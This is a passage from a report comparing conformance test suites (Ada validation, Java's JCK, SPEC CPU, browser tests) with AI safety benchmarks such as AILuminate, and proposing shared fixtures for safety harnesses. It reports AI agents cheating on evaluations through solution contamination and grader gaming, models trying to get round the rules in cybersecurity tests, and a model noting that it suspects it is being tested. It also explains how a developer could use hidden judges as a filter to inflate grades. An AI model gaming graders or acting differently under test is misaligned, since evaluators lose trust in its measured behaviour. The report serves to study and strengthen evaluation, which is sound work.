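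Ken Garlington, another participant in the 1996 discussion, said that adding a test for every bug anyone found was standard practice for safety-critical software. Dewar objected that doing this would soon give the official suite tens of thousands of tests and make it unmanageable. GNAT's own collection of regression tests, which check that old bugs have not returned, was already considerably larger than the official suite.

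### Building towards the suite

Because one failure could block a certificate, vendors had to put the suite ahead of other work. Dewar described a vendor that had the resources either to make all loops run faster or to rework how the compiler calculates constant expressions, but not both. The rework was needed to pass a single obscure test that no customer's program had ever resembled. Customers would prefer the faster loops, but the rules required the vendor to pass the test.

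Dewar sold compilers and had an interest in lighter testing, so the example deserves some caution. It also doesn't show that vendors ignored the standard. In the same year, Heatwole of the compiler maker OC Systems wrote that the company was implementing the new features of Ada 95, the language's second edition, without running the new tests, some of which still had bugs. Heatwole added that the company planned to use the suite once the compiler was mature, and would have wanted the tests even if nobody required them. The suite therefore influenced the last stage of the company's development work more than the first.

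The vendor knew every test in advance, since the laboratory reran the ones the vendor had already passed. The special records in the files could reveal tampering with the suite but not a compiler tuned to it, so a lookup table like the one in *SpecBench* might well have passed. The programme relied mainly on the vendor's signed declaration to guard against deliberate cheating.

### After the mandate

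The Defense Department dropped its requirement to use Ada in 1997 and closed the AJPO in 1998. Demand for validation had already fallen, and some of the facilities had stopped work or handed it to others. Compiler vendors still wanted a way to certify their products, so standards bodies wrote the existing practice into an international standard, ISO/IEC 18009. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada* (1999), renamed the suite the Ada Conformity Assessment Test Suite, or ACATS, and replaced the government's authority with rules for private organizations:

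- A laboratory may not have organizational ties to anyone who makes or sells an Ada compiler.
- The laboratories jointly choose one authority to maintain the suite, and reconfirm the choice every two years.
- Only this authority may settle disputes that depend on the meaning of the language standard. It publishes lists of withdrawn and modified tests, and reports possible defects in the standard to the group responsible for it.
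- Anyone may obtain the suite for no more than the cost of copying and shipping.

A vendor pays the laboratory that tests its compiler, so the vendor could be tempted to look for a lenient laboratory. These rules leave little room for leniency, because every laboratory must use the same tests and follow the same rulings. However, under the draft, only the client receives the report if a compiler fails, and even a successful client can ask for secrecy. The public list of certified compilers therefore doesn't show how many attempts failed.

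The Ada Resource Association, a vendors' group, took over the programme, but formal testing died out because no large buyer insisted on certificates. *Strange story with Ada validation* (Duchêne, 2010) quotes Brukardt's remark that no one was formally doing assessments any more. The suite itself survived. The source code of the GNU Compiler Collection, which contains GNAT, includes a later version with 1,821 tests and about 256,000 lines of code. Compiler developers evidently still found the tests useful, but did not think it worth paying an outsider to witness them.

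### Java's compatibility kit

Sun Microsystems sold Java and owned its conformance suite, the Java Compatibility Kit (JCK). Sun also led the work on the specification for Java SE, the standard edition of the language and its libraries. In 2005 the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, started Harmony, an independent open-source version of Java SE. In August 2006 Apache asked Sun for the kit.

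Sun offered the test suite free if Harmony's users accepted limits on where they could run the software. According to the Apache Software Foundation, people could have used a tested copy on a desktop computer, but not freely on the same computer inside a shopping-mall kiosk or an airport X-ray machine. Open-source licences don't permit such restrictions. In *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, Magnusson (2007) argued on Apache's behalf that Sun's limits also broke the agreement governing Java's specifications, which barred Sun from limiting anyone's right to distribute an independent implementation.

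Apache owned Harmony's code, so it could have released Harmony without passing the test kit, but it could never have called it compatible with Java. Passing the kit also brought a licence to patents that no implementation could avoid, so users of an untested Harmony would have risked being sued. Unlike an Ada compiler maker who lost a certificate by failing a test, Apache had not failed anything but could not take the test on terms it could accept.

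Oracle bought Sun and kept the restriction. In December 2010 the committee that oversaw Java's specifications approved Java SE 7 with similar licence terms, and Apache gave up its seat. The Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* states that most committee members, including Oracle, had publicly opposed such restrictions. Apache retired Harmony the following year.

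Oracle gives the kit free to developers whose implementations are based on code from OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java that Sun started, according to OpenJDK's *Gaining Access to the JCK*. Oracle's *The OpenJDK Community TCK License Agreement (OCTLA)* (2018) explains that makers of independent implementations need a commercial licence, and that the fees help to fund Java's development. Test suites need funding, and the Ada programme faded once a government stopped paying. But these terms charge for testing separately written implementations, which are the ones most likely to expose an error in the code that OpenJDK-based implementations share.

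The AJPO had also controlled the use of a name. In 1987 it allowed a vendor to call a non-conforming product an Ada compiler only beside a clear statement of how it fell short. The 1999 draft let any vendor claim conformity without certification, though buyers who wanted proof could ask for a certificate. But the AJPO sold no compilers, so it gained nothing by keeping one off the market. Web Platform Tests avoids the conflict of interest differently, since no single company runs it.

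### Accrediting AI evaluators

Current guidance for third-party AI evaluators is much less demanding than the Ada programme was. The International Network only makes recommendations, and NIST's draft practices are voluntary. An Ada facility needed a revocable charter, and it had to run the official suite and obey rulings on disputed tests. An equivalent scheme for AI would require evaluators to pass common fixtures before their scores counted, and to requalify whenever the fixtures changed. The fixtures would also need an owner who neither develops models nor sells evaluations. The Ada rule that failed tests stay private would be a poor one to copy, because a developer could then commission several evaluations of a model and publish only the favourable ones.

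## Tuning to a known test: SPEC CPU and AILuminate

Processor makers, like the makers of Ada compilers, know their tests in advance. They have a strong reason to tune their products to these tests, because buyers compare chips by their speed on published programs. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which runs the best-known of these speed tests, gives everyone the programs and forbids some ways of speeding them up. MLCommons, a non-profit that publishes a chatbot safety benchmark called AILuminate, has similar rules but keeps half of its prompts secret.

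### SPEC's rule on optimization

The rules that SPEC (2020) set for SPEC CPU 2017 cover 43 programs in four suites. SPEC supplies the source code, while the tester supplies the computer and the compiler, so a score measures both. The tester runs each program three times and takes the median time, or twice and takes the slower time. The output has to match the expected output. For *n* programs, the overall score is the geometric mean

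score = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where each *r* is a program's time on an old reference machine divided by its time on the tested one. The geometric mean limits how much a single program can contribute. If a compiler doubles the speed of one program in a suite of ten, the score rises by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 7%.

Under rule 1.4, anyone who publishes a result implicitly claims that the optimizations behind it produce correct, faster code for a class of programs larger than the SPEC suites. The vendor must also recommend these optimizations for such programs, and document and support them. Another rule bans compiler options that mention the names of a SPEC program's files, variables or subroutines. This stops only the crudest tuning, since a compiler can also recognize a program by its structure. SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimization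 that happens to help its programs from one that exclusively targets them.

SPEC assumes that testers are honest and relies on competitors, rather than an independent auditor, to check their results. Members review results before SPEC publishes them. Any member can also demand the raw files behind a public claim, and the tester must hand them over within ten working days. If SPEC finds a violation, it can require a new test or a more general optimization.

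### The ruling on Intel's compiler

In February 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had broken this principle. The compiler sped up xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents, by using what SPEC called "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". SPEC said the resulting change to the program had "narrow applicability", so it would publish no more results that used the change.

SPEC added a note with this ruling to the existing results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) put the number of these results at well over 2,000. The site's follow-up the next day, *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, raised it to over 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reported over 2,600. These figures count published test results, not processor models.

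The note does not explain how SPEC discovered the optimization, but TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal audit at SPEC. SPEC used milder wording than some headlines, which called the results invalid, and it left the results in its database "for historical reference". ServeTheHome checked about 100 records and found the note on results from a 2022 version of the compiler but not on those from version 2023.2.3. This suggests that Intel had already removed or changed the optimization.

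Overall scores probably rose only modestly, because xalancbmk is one of ten programs in its suite. If the compiler made that program 50% faster, the suite's score would rise by about 4%.

This tuning was possible because the test program is public, but that also makes the tuning easier to prove, since anyone with the compiler can alter the program slightly and see whether the speed-up disappears. Enforcement was still slow. The result in SPEC (2023), one of those that now carry the note, dates from March 2023, so buyers could have relied on it for more than ten months before the note was added. The ruling also affected server makers such as Dell, which had used the compiler for their own results.

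A reader's comment under ServeTheHome's article suggests that such cases may be unintentional, because compiler developers rerun the same tests before every release and the compiler gradually adapts to them. SPEC's rule covers this kind of overfitting as well as deliberate gaming, because it depends on whether an optimization helps other programs, whatever its author intended.

SPEC's other defence is to replace the programs. SPEC (2026) announced SPEC CPU 2026, with 52 benchmarks, on 5 May. Replacement removes much of the benefit of tuning to the old programs, but compiler makers had about nine years to study the previous set. SPEC still has a procedure for results that break the new suites' rules.

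### What fixed programs miss

Compilers can also have serious faults that a familiar set of tests misses, even when nobody is gaming it. The best-known evidence comes from Csmith, the random C program generator that Regehr later used on the compiler written by Claude. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr compiled each random program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

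GCC and LLVM, two of those compilers, already had large test suites. The researchers measured how much of each compiler's code its suite ran, then added 10,000 Csmith programs. The share of lines run rose by less than one percentage point. Many of the bugs were therefore probably in code that the suites already ran, but not with the combinations of inputs that triggered the bugs.

Developers can't tune a compiler in advance to test programs that haven't been generated yet, but safety prompts are harder to generate this way. Two correct compilers should produce programs with the same output, whereas two safe chatbots can answer a prompt quite differently, so a disagreement between them is little evidence that either is unsafe. MLCommons instead paid suppliers to write a large stock of prompts and kept half of them hidden.

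### AILuminate's prompts

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which MLCommons developed with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The benchmark sends a chatbot one prompt at a time and counts the replies that violate a written standard.

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
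| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; intellectual property; privacy; defamation; hate |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialized advice on elections, finance, health or law |

The standard settles some cases that evaluators might otherwise mark differently. For example, it allows a character in a story to encourage a bank robbery but doesn't allow the chatbot itself to do so. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is inaccurate.

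MLCommons randomly divided prompts written by three suppliers into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per category. Some prompts imitate a user who asks openly for something harmful, while others imitate a user who adds a misleading excuse. Developers can obtain the practice set to find weaknesses in their systems. The official set, which determines the grades, is confidential. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve to rotate into the official set and look for signs of overfitting.

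AILuminate's rules resemble SPEC's. Developers may not use techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, such as detecting the benchmark's topics and refusing to discuss them. The licence forbids training on the practice prompts, and an advertised system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety filters as the tested one. MLCommons can ban a system permanently, even for an accidental violation. It enforces the rules through technical checks and periodic declarations from developers.

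### Secret judges

A group of LLM judges marks the replies. Some are open models that MLCommons trained further on replies to practice prompts, each of which three people had marked. Others are general-purpose models with special instructions. MLCommons can also adjust how a judge's verdict depends on its confidence, which it measures by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over the judge's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". With natural logarithms, a judge that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06, while a 60% and 40% split has an entropy of 0.67. Adjusting the threshold lets MLCommons trade missed violations against false alarms. Another rule combines the judges' verdicts into one.

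MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses as judges, what it trained them on or how it combines them. If a developer had the judges, it could run them inside its own chatbot and replace every reply they flagged with a refusal. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's replies are violations and the judges catch nine out of ten. Filtering would reduce the true rate to 0.3%, but its measured rate would be zero. A chatbot that started with 10% violations would get the same result, although 1% of its replies would still be violations.

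### Grades against a reference

A system's score *S* is the percentage of its replies that the judges mark as violations. Most grades depend on the ratio

*S*\* = *S*(system) / *S*(reference)

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the worse of their scores as the reference, so at least two such systems always earn "Good" or better.

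| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | *S*\* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to below 3 |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more |

As small open models improve, the same violation rate can earn a lower grade, so grades from different years are not directly comparable.

MLCommons tuned the judges to miss few violations, so they often flag acceptable replies. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less for grades because the judges also wrongly flag the reference system's replies, but the errors do not cancel out. Suppose the judges catch every violation and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable replies. A system with a true violation rate of 0.5% would score about 2.5%, and a reference with a true rate of 2% would score about 4%. The ratio of the true rates is 0.25, which is "Very Good", but the ratio of the measured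 rates is 0.63, which is only "Good". No system could earn "Excellent", because that grade allows at most 12 flagged replies in 12,000 and the judges would wrongly flag about 240.

In February 2025 MLCommons released version 1.1 of AILuminate with French prompts, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported. In mid-2026 MLCommons still called the main safety benchmark version 1.0. It had published results for English and French and was still developing support for Chinese and Hindi. A separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safeguards, was at draft version 0.5. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on the ordinary prompts, but every model tested did worse under jailbreaks.

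### Practice prompts against hidden ones

MLCommons does not appear to have published how much better systems do on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones. The comparison would be valuable because both sets come from the same random draw, so the hidden set should be no harder. For a system with a true violation rate of 2%, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 12,000 would be

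√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 12,000) ≈ 0.18 percentage points

A gap of more than about 0.35 points would therefore be hard to attribute to chance. In a single category, with 1,000 prompts per set, the gap would have to exceed about 1.2 points. Both margins should be somewhat wider in practice, because suppliers wrote some prompts as variants of one another.

Even equal scores on the two prompt sets would not rule out overfitting. The same three suppliers wrote both sets, so a developer who trained a model on the suppliers' style could improve both scores equally without making the model safer with real users. Detecting this would require prompts written by someone else.

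### Known tests and fresh tests

*Contamination* means that test items or their answers are in a model's training data. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recall an early sign from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones.

The largest recent gap comes from guard models, which classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared their accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91% to 34%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.3 points. The new prompts can't have been much harder for every model, since Granite-Guardian's accuracy fell so little. Qwen3Guard's 34% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was systematically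 wrong about this kind of prompt. Training on the public prompts could explain its high first score, but the new set may also have contained types of attack that the public prompts lacked. MLCommons considered guard models of this kind when it assembled its judges, so its judges may also need checking on unfamiliar replies.

Other evidence is weaker or more mixed. The forum post *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* compared models' replies to a published prompt with their replies to reworded versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all of them. Llama 2 complied more often as the prompts approached the length of the published one, and continued to do so with much longer prompts, so length seems to have mattered more than familiarity. Comparing the published prompt only with shorter ones could easily have made this look like an effect of publication.

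A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Meta reported that its model Muse Spark said it suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal tests, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. The public tests may have been in the model's training data, or they may just look more like tests. The figures measure how often the model mentioned a test, not whether it behaved differently as a result.

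### Agents that cheat during a test

Hidden items protect a benchmark before the test begins, but an agent with tools can still find an illegitimate way to succeed while working on a task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes what CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, found in its own records. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition depends on the evaluator's purpose, so nobody has to decide what the model intended.

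They distinguish two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent obtains information that gives away the answer, for example by finding it online. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Runs that succeeded by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
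| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to change a ranking unless two models are very close, but a rate of 4.8% could. The UK institute reported a higher rate of attempts in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time. These figures can't be compared with CAISI's, because CAISI counted only cheating that led to a successful result.

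Evaluators can easily miss such rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 0.3% of runs, an evaluator who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has a 74% chance of seeing no cheating (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system built on Inspect in which language models read every transcript and score it against a list of known risks for that benchmark.

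Keeping tasks secret helps against solution contamination, since nobody can publish the answer to a task they have never seen. It does little against grader gaming, because an agent can exploit a scoring flaw just as easily on a new task. Hamin and Edelman recommend countering grader gaming by closing the loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. They also want each benchmark to specify what agents are allowed to do. This would make evaluators' scores easier to compare, because an agent that may search the internet is taking a different test from one that may not.

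### The cost of secrecy

In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping a benchmark's questions, its answers or both private to reduce contamination. Hiding only the answers can work for exam questions, but it is nearly useless for a test of refusals, because anyone who reads a request for help with a crime knows the expected response is a refusal. The prompts in these tests therefore have to be secret.

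Outsiders can't check hidden prompts for errors. Rival browser teams found the faulty subtests in Acid3 because they could read them. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, at most 750 in total, across four languages. MLCommons also analysed the collection statistically, but that is unlikely to reveal that a particular prompt is ambiguous or in the wrong category.

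Secrecy also requires trust in whoever holds the prompts. Employees of Google and Meta helped write the AILuminate paper, and those companies' systems were among the first to be graded. Companies that sponsored the project could also choose to have their own systems included. Nothing suggests that anyone passed on hidden prompts, but outsiders have no way to verify that no one did. Truong and colleagues point to NIST's tests of face-recognition software, which also use secret data. NIST has less of a conflict of interest because it does not sell such software.

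The official prompts are hard to keep secret in any case. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send it every prompt, and the developer could record them. Suppose a developer trained its model until it no longer violated the standard on any recorded prompt, while its violation rate on new prompts stayed at 2%. If MLCommons then replaced 10% of the official set, the overall rate would be only 0.2%. But the 1,200 new prompts would produce about 24 violations and the 10,800 old ones none, which would expose the training. MLCommons says it periodically introduces new prompts and compares results on new and old ones. It also says it does not search the internet for leaked prompts.

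The main practical drawback of secrecy for independent evaluators is that they can't debug a harness on hidden items. When the American and Singaporean institutes disagreed on GSM8K, they read the transcripts together and found the cause. Suppose an outside laboratory built its own harness for AILuminate and measured 3% violations where MLCommons reported 1.5%. Without access to the secret prompts, the laboratory could not see which replies the two had marked differently. It could compare results on the practice set, but because the judges are also secret, it still could not find out why the judges' verdicts differed from its own. Secrecy also doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing settings that reverse a ranking, and it makes this harder for others to notice.

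### Public fixtures for private tests

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Much of this is sensible, and the SAT, the American college admission test, works this way. But they count the rules for matching replies to the answer key and for combining marks as content. Harnesses often differ by accident in these rules, so hiding the rules would make scores less consistent and protect very little.

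A model developer who obtains a hidden prompt can train the model to handle it and earn a better grade than the model deserves. But a scorer fixture need not reveal any live prompt, because its stored reply can answer an invented question or one the benchmark no longer uses. Training a model on the fixtures would mostly teach it to state its answers in a form that parsers read correctly, which would remove a source of error.

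Publishing a parser could help a developer exploit a weakness in it, such as giving credit to a reply that lists every option. But a public fixture that marks this reply "incorrect" would require every harness to close the loophole. If evaluators held back some fixtures to detect overfitting, the set would be small, and they would never have to send it to a model developer.

LLM judges need more caution. If MLCommons published its judges' verdicts on very many replies, a developer could train a model to imitate them and use it as the filter that MLCommons is trying to prevent. A few hundred replies marked by people would carry much less of that risk and would be enough to reveal large differences in how two evaluators' judges apply the standard.

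## What the cases imply for a suite that tests safety harnesses

The record of earlier shared tests gives some idea of how much of a safety harness public fixtures could cover.

| Case | Under test | Owner of the tests | What prevails in a dispute | Gaming or overfitting | Evidence of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid3 | Browsers | Ian Hickson and the Web Standards Project | Hickson's corrections, guided by the specifications | Partial SVG fonts, built for the last few points | Rival browsers reached 100, partly through narrow fixes |
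| Web Platform Tests | Browser engines | No single company | The group that maintains the specification | Easily generated subtests distort the pass rate; no known abuse | Interop's score for tests that all four browsers pass rose from 25 to 95 in 2025 |
| Test262 | JavaScript engines | TC39 | TC39, which sometimes changes the specification to match the engines | No clear case | Popular engines still failed 5% to 15% of the tests in 2020 |
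| html5lib-tests | HTML parsers | An open-source project | The HTML5 specification | JustHTML's author had an agent delete code that no test ran | Parsers in several languages pass nearly every test |
| MongoDB's test files | Database drivers | MongoDB | MongoDB, which also writes the specifications | The Node.js driver passed but departed from the specification | Bug rates fell in four of five drivers |
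| Ada validation | Compilers | The US Defense Department | The Ada Joint Program Office's ruling | Vendors put obscure tests ahead of faster code | Laboratories accepted one another's certificates but did not routinely compare results |
| SPEC CPU 2017 | Computers and compilers | SPEC | SPEC's ruling | Intel's compiler relied on knowledge of a test program | Members review one another's results |
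| AILuminate | Chatbots | MLCommons | MLCommons' written standard, applied by secret judges | No published case | Outside laboratories cannot fully check a grade |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | Models and agents | The institutes | Discussion of transcripts | No sign of any | Debugging cut one gap on GSM8K from 6.5 points to 0.2 |

Consistency improved most clearly where teams could read the tests or transcripts and trace a difference to its cause, as in Interop, MongoDB's drivers and GSM8K. The makers of browsers, compilers and parsers also had detailed specifications to consult. Safety benchmarks seldom have them, so a harness suite should start with steps whose expected results hardly anyone would dispute.

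### Layers with exact answers

| Layer | What the suite stores | What the harness must produce | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item selection | A dataset version and a sampling rule | A hash of the selected items | Exact |
| Prompt text | An item and a named template | The text it would send | Exact |
| Scoring | A saved reply and the correct answer | The expected mark | Exact |
| Must-fail cases | Replies and agent runs that deserve no credit | A fail | Exact |
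| Scripted agent runs | A starting state and a list of tool calls | The expected final state and mark | Exact on named facts |
| Judge decisions | Replies with human labels | Verdicts | Within limits on misses and false alarms |
| Live runs | A fixed open-weight model and settings | A score and a mark for each item | Within a tolerance |

A hash is a short string computed from data, and it almost always changes if even one character of the data does. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, comparing hashes would have shown whether the three harnesses drew the same 300 items from seed 42. The hash has to cover the items' text as well as their identifiers, because a dataset's maintainers can edit a question without changing its identifier. The suite also has to standardize details such as line endings, or identical questions will produce different hashes. Two evaluators who hold a secret benchmark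 could also compare hashes to confirm that they have the same prompts without showing them to anyone else.

An evaluator could still use any prompt template in its own tests, but a template's name would refer to the same text everywhere. The check can cover everything an open-weights model receives, but only the request sent to a hosted model, because the developer's servers add the chat template afterwards.

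Some evaluators already test scoring with stored replies. Inspect Evals is a community collection of benchmarks for Inspect, UK AISI's harness, and its *Technical Contribution Guide* asks contributors to test their code with a stand-in model that returns fixed replies. These tests check only code written for Inspect. If contributors moved the replies and expected scores into plain data files, the developers of lm-eval and HELM could run the same tests.

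The calculations a harness performs after scoring also have exact answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate replies for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted every rating of 3 or more as a success, and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5. A fixture with ten stored ratings and a stated cutoff would reveal a harness that used the wrong cutoff.

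Must-fail cases, like MongoDB's valid-fail files, catch scorers that are too lenient. Harbor, an open-source harness for testing agents, has a check for scorers that are too strict. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Harbor's developers convert existing benchmarks to its format, they normally check that each task's reference solution earns full marks. This check would not catch a scorer that passed everything.

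*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of excessive leniency in τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the customer to a human without returning either. The scorer checked that the database was unchanged, which it was, so the agent passed. Scoring a stored run in which the agent does nothing would have exposed the fault. For a safety benchmark, the suite's developers would first have to decide how to score such a run, since an empty reply contains no harm but is not a refusal either.

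In a scripted agent run, a stored list of tool calls replaces the model. The harness runs the calls in a fresh environment, with a fixed clock and no internet access, then scores the final state. Evaluators' results can match exactly, but the suite should compare only facts that matter to the task. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 agent runs on four benchmarks and found that the official verdict was wrong in 92 of them. One benchmark failed some agents over punctuation or data fields unrelated to the request. In another case, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scorer searched for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

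Vaghasiya and colleagues also built a benchmark that checks specified facts first and uses an LLM judge only for qualities such as clear communication. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19. They designed the tasks and the scorer together, so evaluators who add such checks to an existing benchmark may match experts less often.

Scripted runs also have to use the same interface as live agents. In Harbor's version of GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated phone and office apps, the reference solutions passed all 800 tasks. But in all four tasks that later reached human reviewers, the events the scorer was waiting for never happened, so every agent ran out of time. Harbor has one mode for GAIA2's own agent and another for command-line agents. The reference solutions ran in the first mode, which is probably why they didn't reveal the fault.

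### Where exact agreement stops

Exact agreement is impossible when an LLM judge decides whether a reply is harmful. Server conditions can change the judge's verdict on a borderline reply. The larger obstacle is that people disagree about what counts as harmful, so there is no undisputed answer for the suite to store. A suite can still require exact results from the code that reads the judge's output and combines several verdicts.

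Many researchers never say what they count as harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a model to make it misbehave). Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The team then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models had produced under one kind of attack. One researcher labelled the replies by hand and found 48 harmful. The table compares four of the evaluators with those labels, and adds an imaginary one that never flags anything.

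| Evaluator | Harmful replies missed, of 48 | Other replies flagged, of 992 | Verdicts that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% |
| Flag nothing | 48 | 0 | 95.4% |

Accuracy is a poor requirement when harm is rare, since an evaluator that flags nothing is more accurate than OpenAI Moderation. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier are almost equally accurate, but one misses 3 harmful replies and the other misses 21.

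The choice of evaluator also affected which model looked safer. Human labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too small a difference to mean much. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Most of the Llama 3 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed were fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation received only the replies, not the requests, and often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

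Flagging a refusal is clearly an error, but other disagreements come from different definitions. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation flagged it as violence, whereas the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could cause harm, two questions that evaluators tend to mix. A suite could store a label for each. It should also have several people label every reply, because Wan and colleagues' labels come from one person, who could not always check factual claims.

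Other studies find similar disagreement. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges, one of which followed AILuminate's procedure. Their overall agreement was about 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.67. Disagreement also varies by topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), all the LLM judges rated fewer than 10% of the requests about violence as safe, but on another kind of misuse, most judges rated most requests as safe and one judge disagreed. A suite that covered only violence would make these judges look more consistent than they are.

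A suite can also look better than it should if it contains only clear cases. To get reliable labels, *Do Encoders Suffice?* kept only replies that no judge flagged or that at least five of the seven did. That is reasonable for training a classifier, but almost any judge would do well on such a set. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 43 replies they disagreed on, so a suite should deliberately include extra contested replies.

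### Two judges and 400 labelled replies

Suppose a suite holds 400 labelled replies, of which 80 are harmful, and requires judges to be 92% accurate. Two judges each get 368 right and 32 wrong. If all of Judge A's errors are false alarms, it reports 112 harmful replies, or 28%. If all of Judge B's errors are misses, it reports 48, or 12%. Both judges meet the requirement, yet their harm rates are 16 points apart. For either judge,

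measured rate − true rate = (false alarms − misses) / 400

so 16 points is the largest gap possible with 32 errors each.

Requiring the right total would not solve the problem. A judge with 16 false alarms and 16 misses reports exactly 20%, the true rate. It flags 5% of acceptable replies (16 of 320) and misses 20% of harmful ones (16 of 80). If an evaluator then uses it on a model whose replies are harmful 2% of the time, it will report

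0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%

or more than three times the true rate. A suite should therefore limit misses and false alarms separately.

The suite could also limit the gap between two judges' harm rates. If the judges never make an error on the same reply, they disagree on 64 of the 400 replies. Even if neither judge is stricter in general, those disagreements will rarely split evenly, and the standard error of the gap is √64 / 400, or 2 percentage points. A limit of about 4 points, or two standard errors, is enforceable, but under a tighter one a judge could fail because of which replies happened to be in the set. Halving the limit to 2 points would take about 1,600 labelled replies.

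A tolerance of four points is reasonable when a fifth of replies are harmful, but it is nearly as large as the harm rate in Wan and colleagues' labels. For behaviour that rare, evaluators would need a much larger set of acceptable replies to measure false alarms, and people would have to read the flagged replies from each live test.

### Live runs within a tolerance

A live run sends a fixed open-weight model's replies through the whole harness. It can reveal faults that stored replies can't, such as a missing length limit or a wrong chat template. Suppose two harnesses run the same 1,000 items and, because of rounding and similar effects, give different marks on 10% of them. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.10 / 1,000), or 1 point, so a fair tolerance would be about 2 points. If the marks differ on 40% of items, as with the worst combinations that Masoudian and colleagues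 tested, the tolerance doubles to 4 points. A parser error that affects 1% of replies would fall within either tolerance, so the suite needs stored replies as well.

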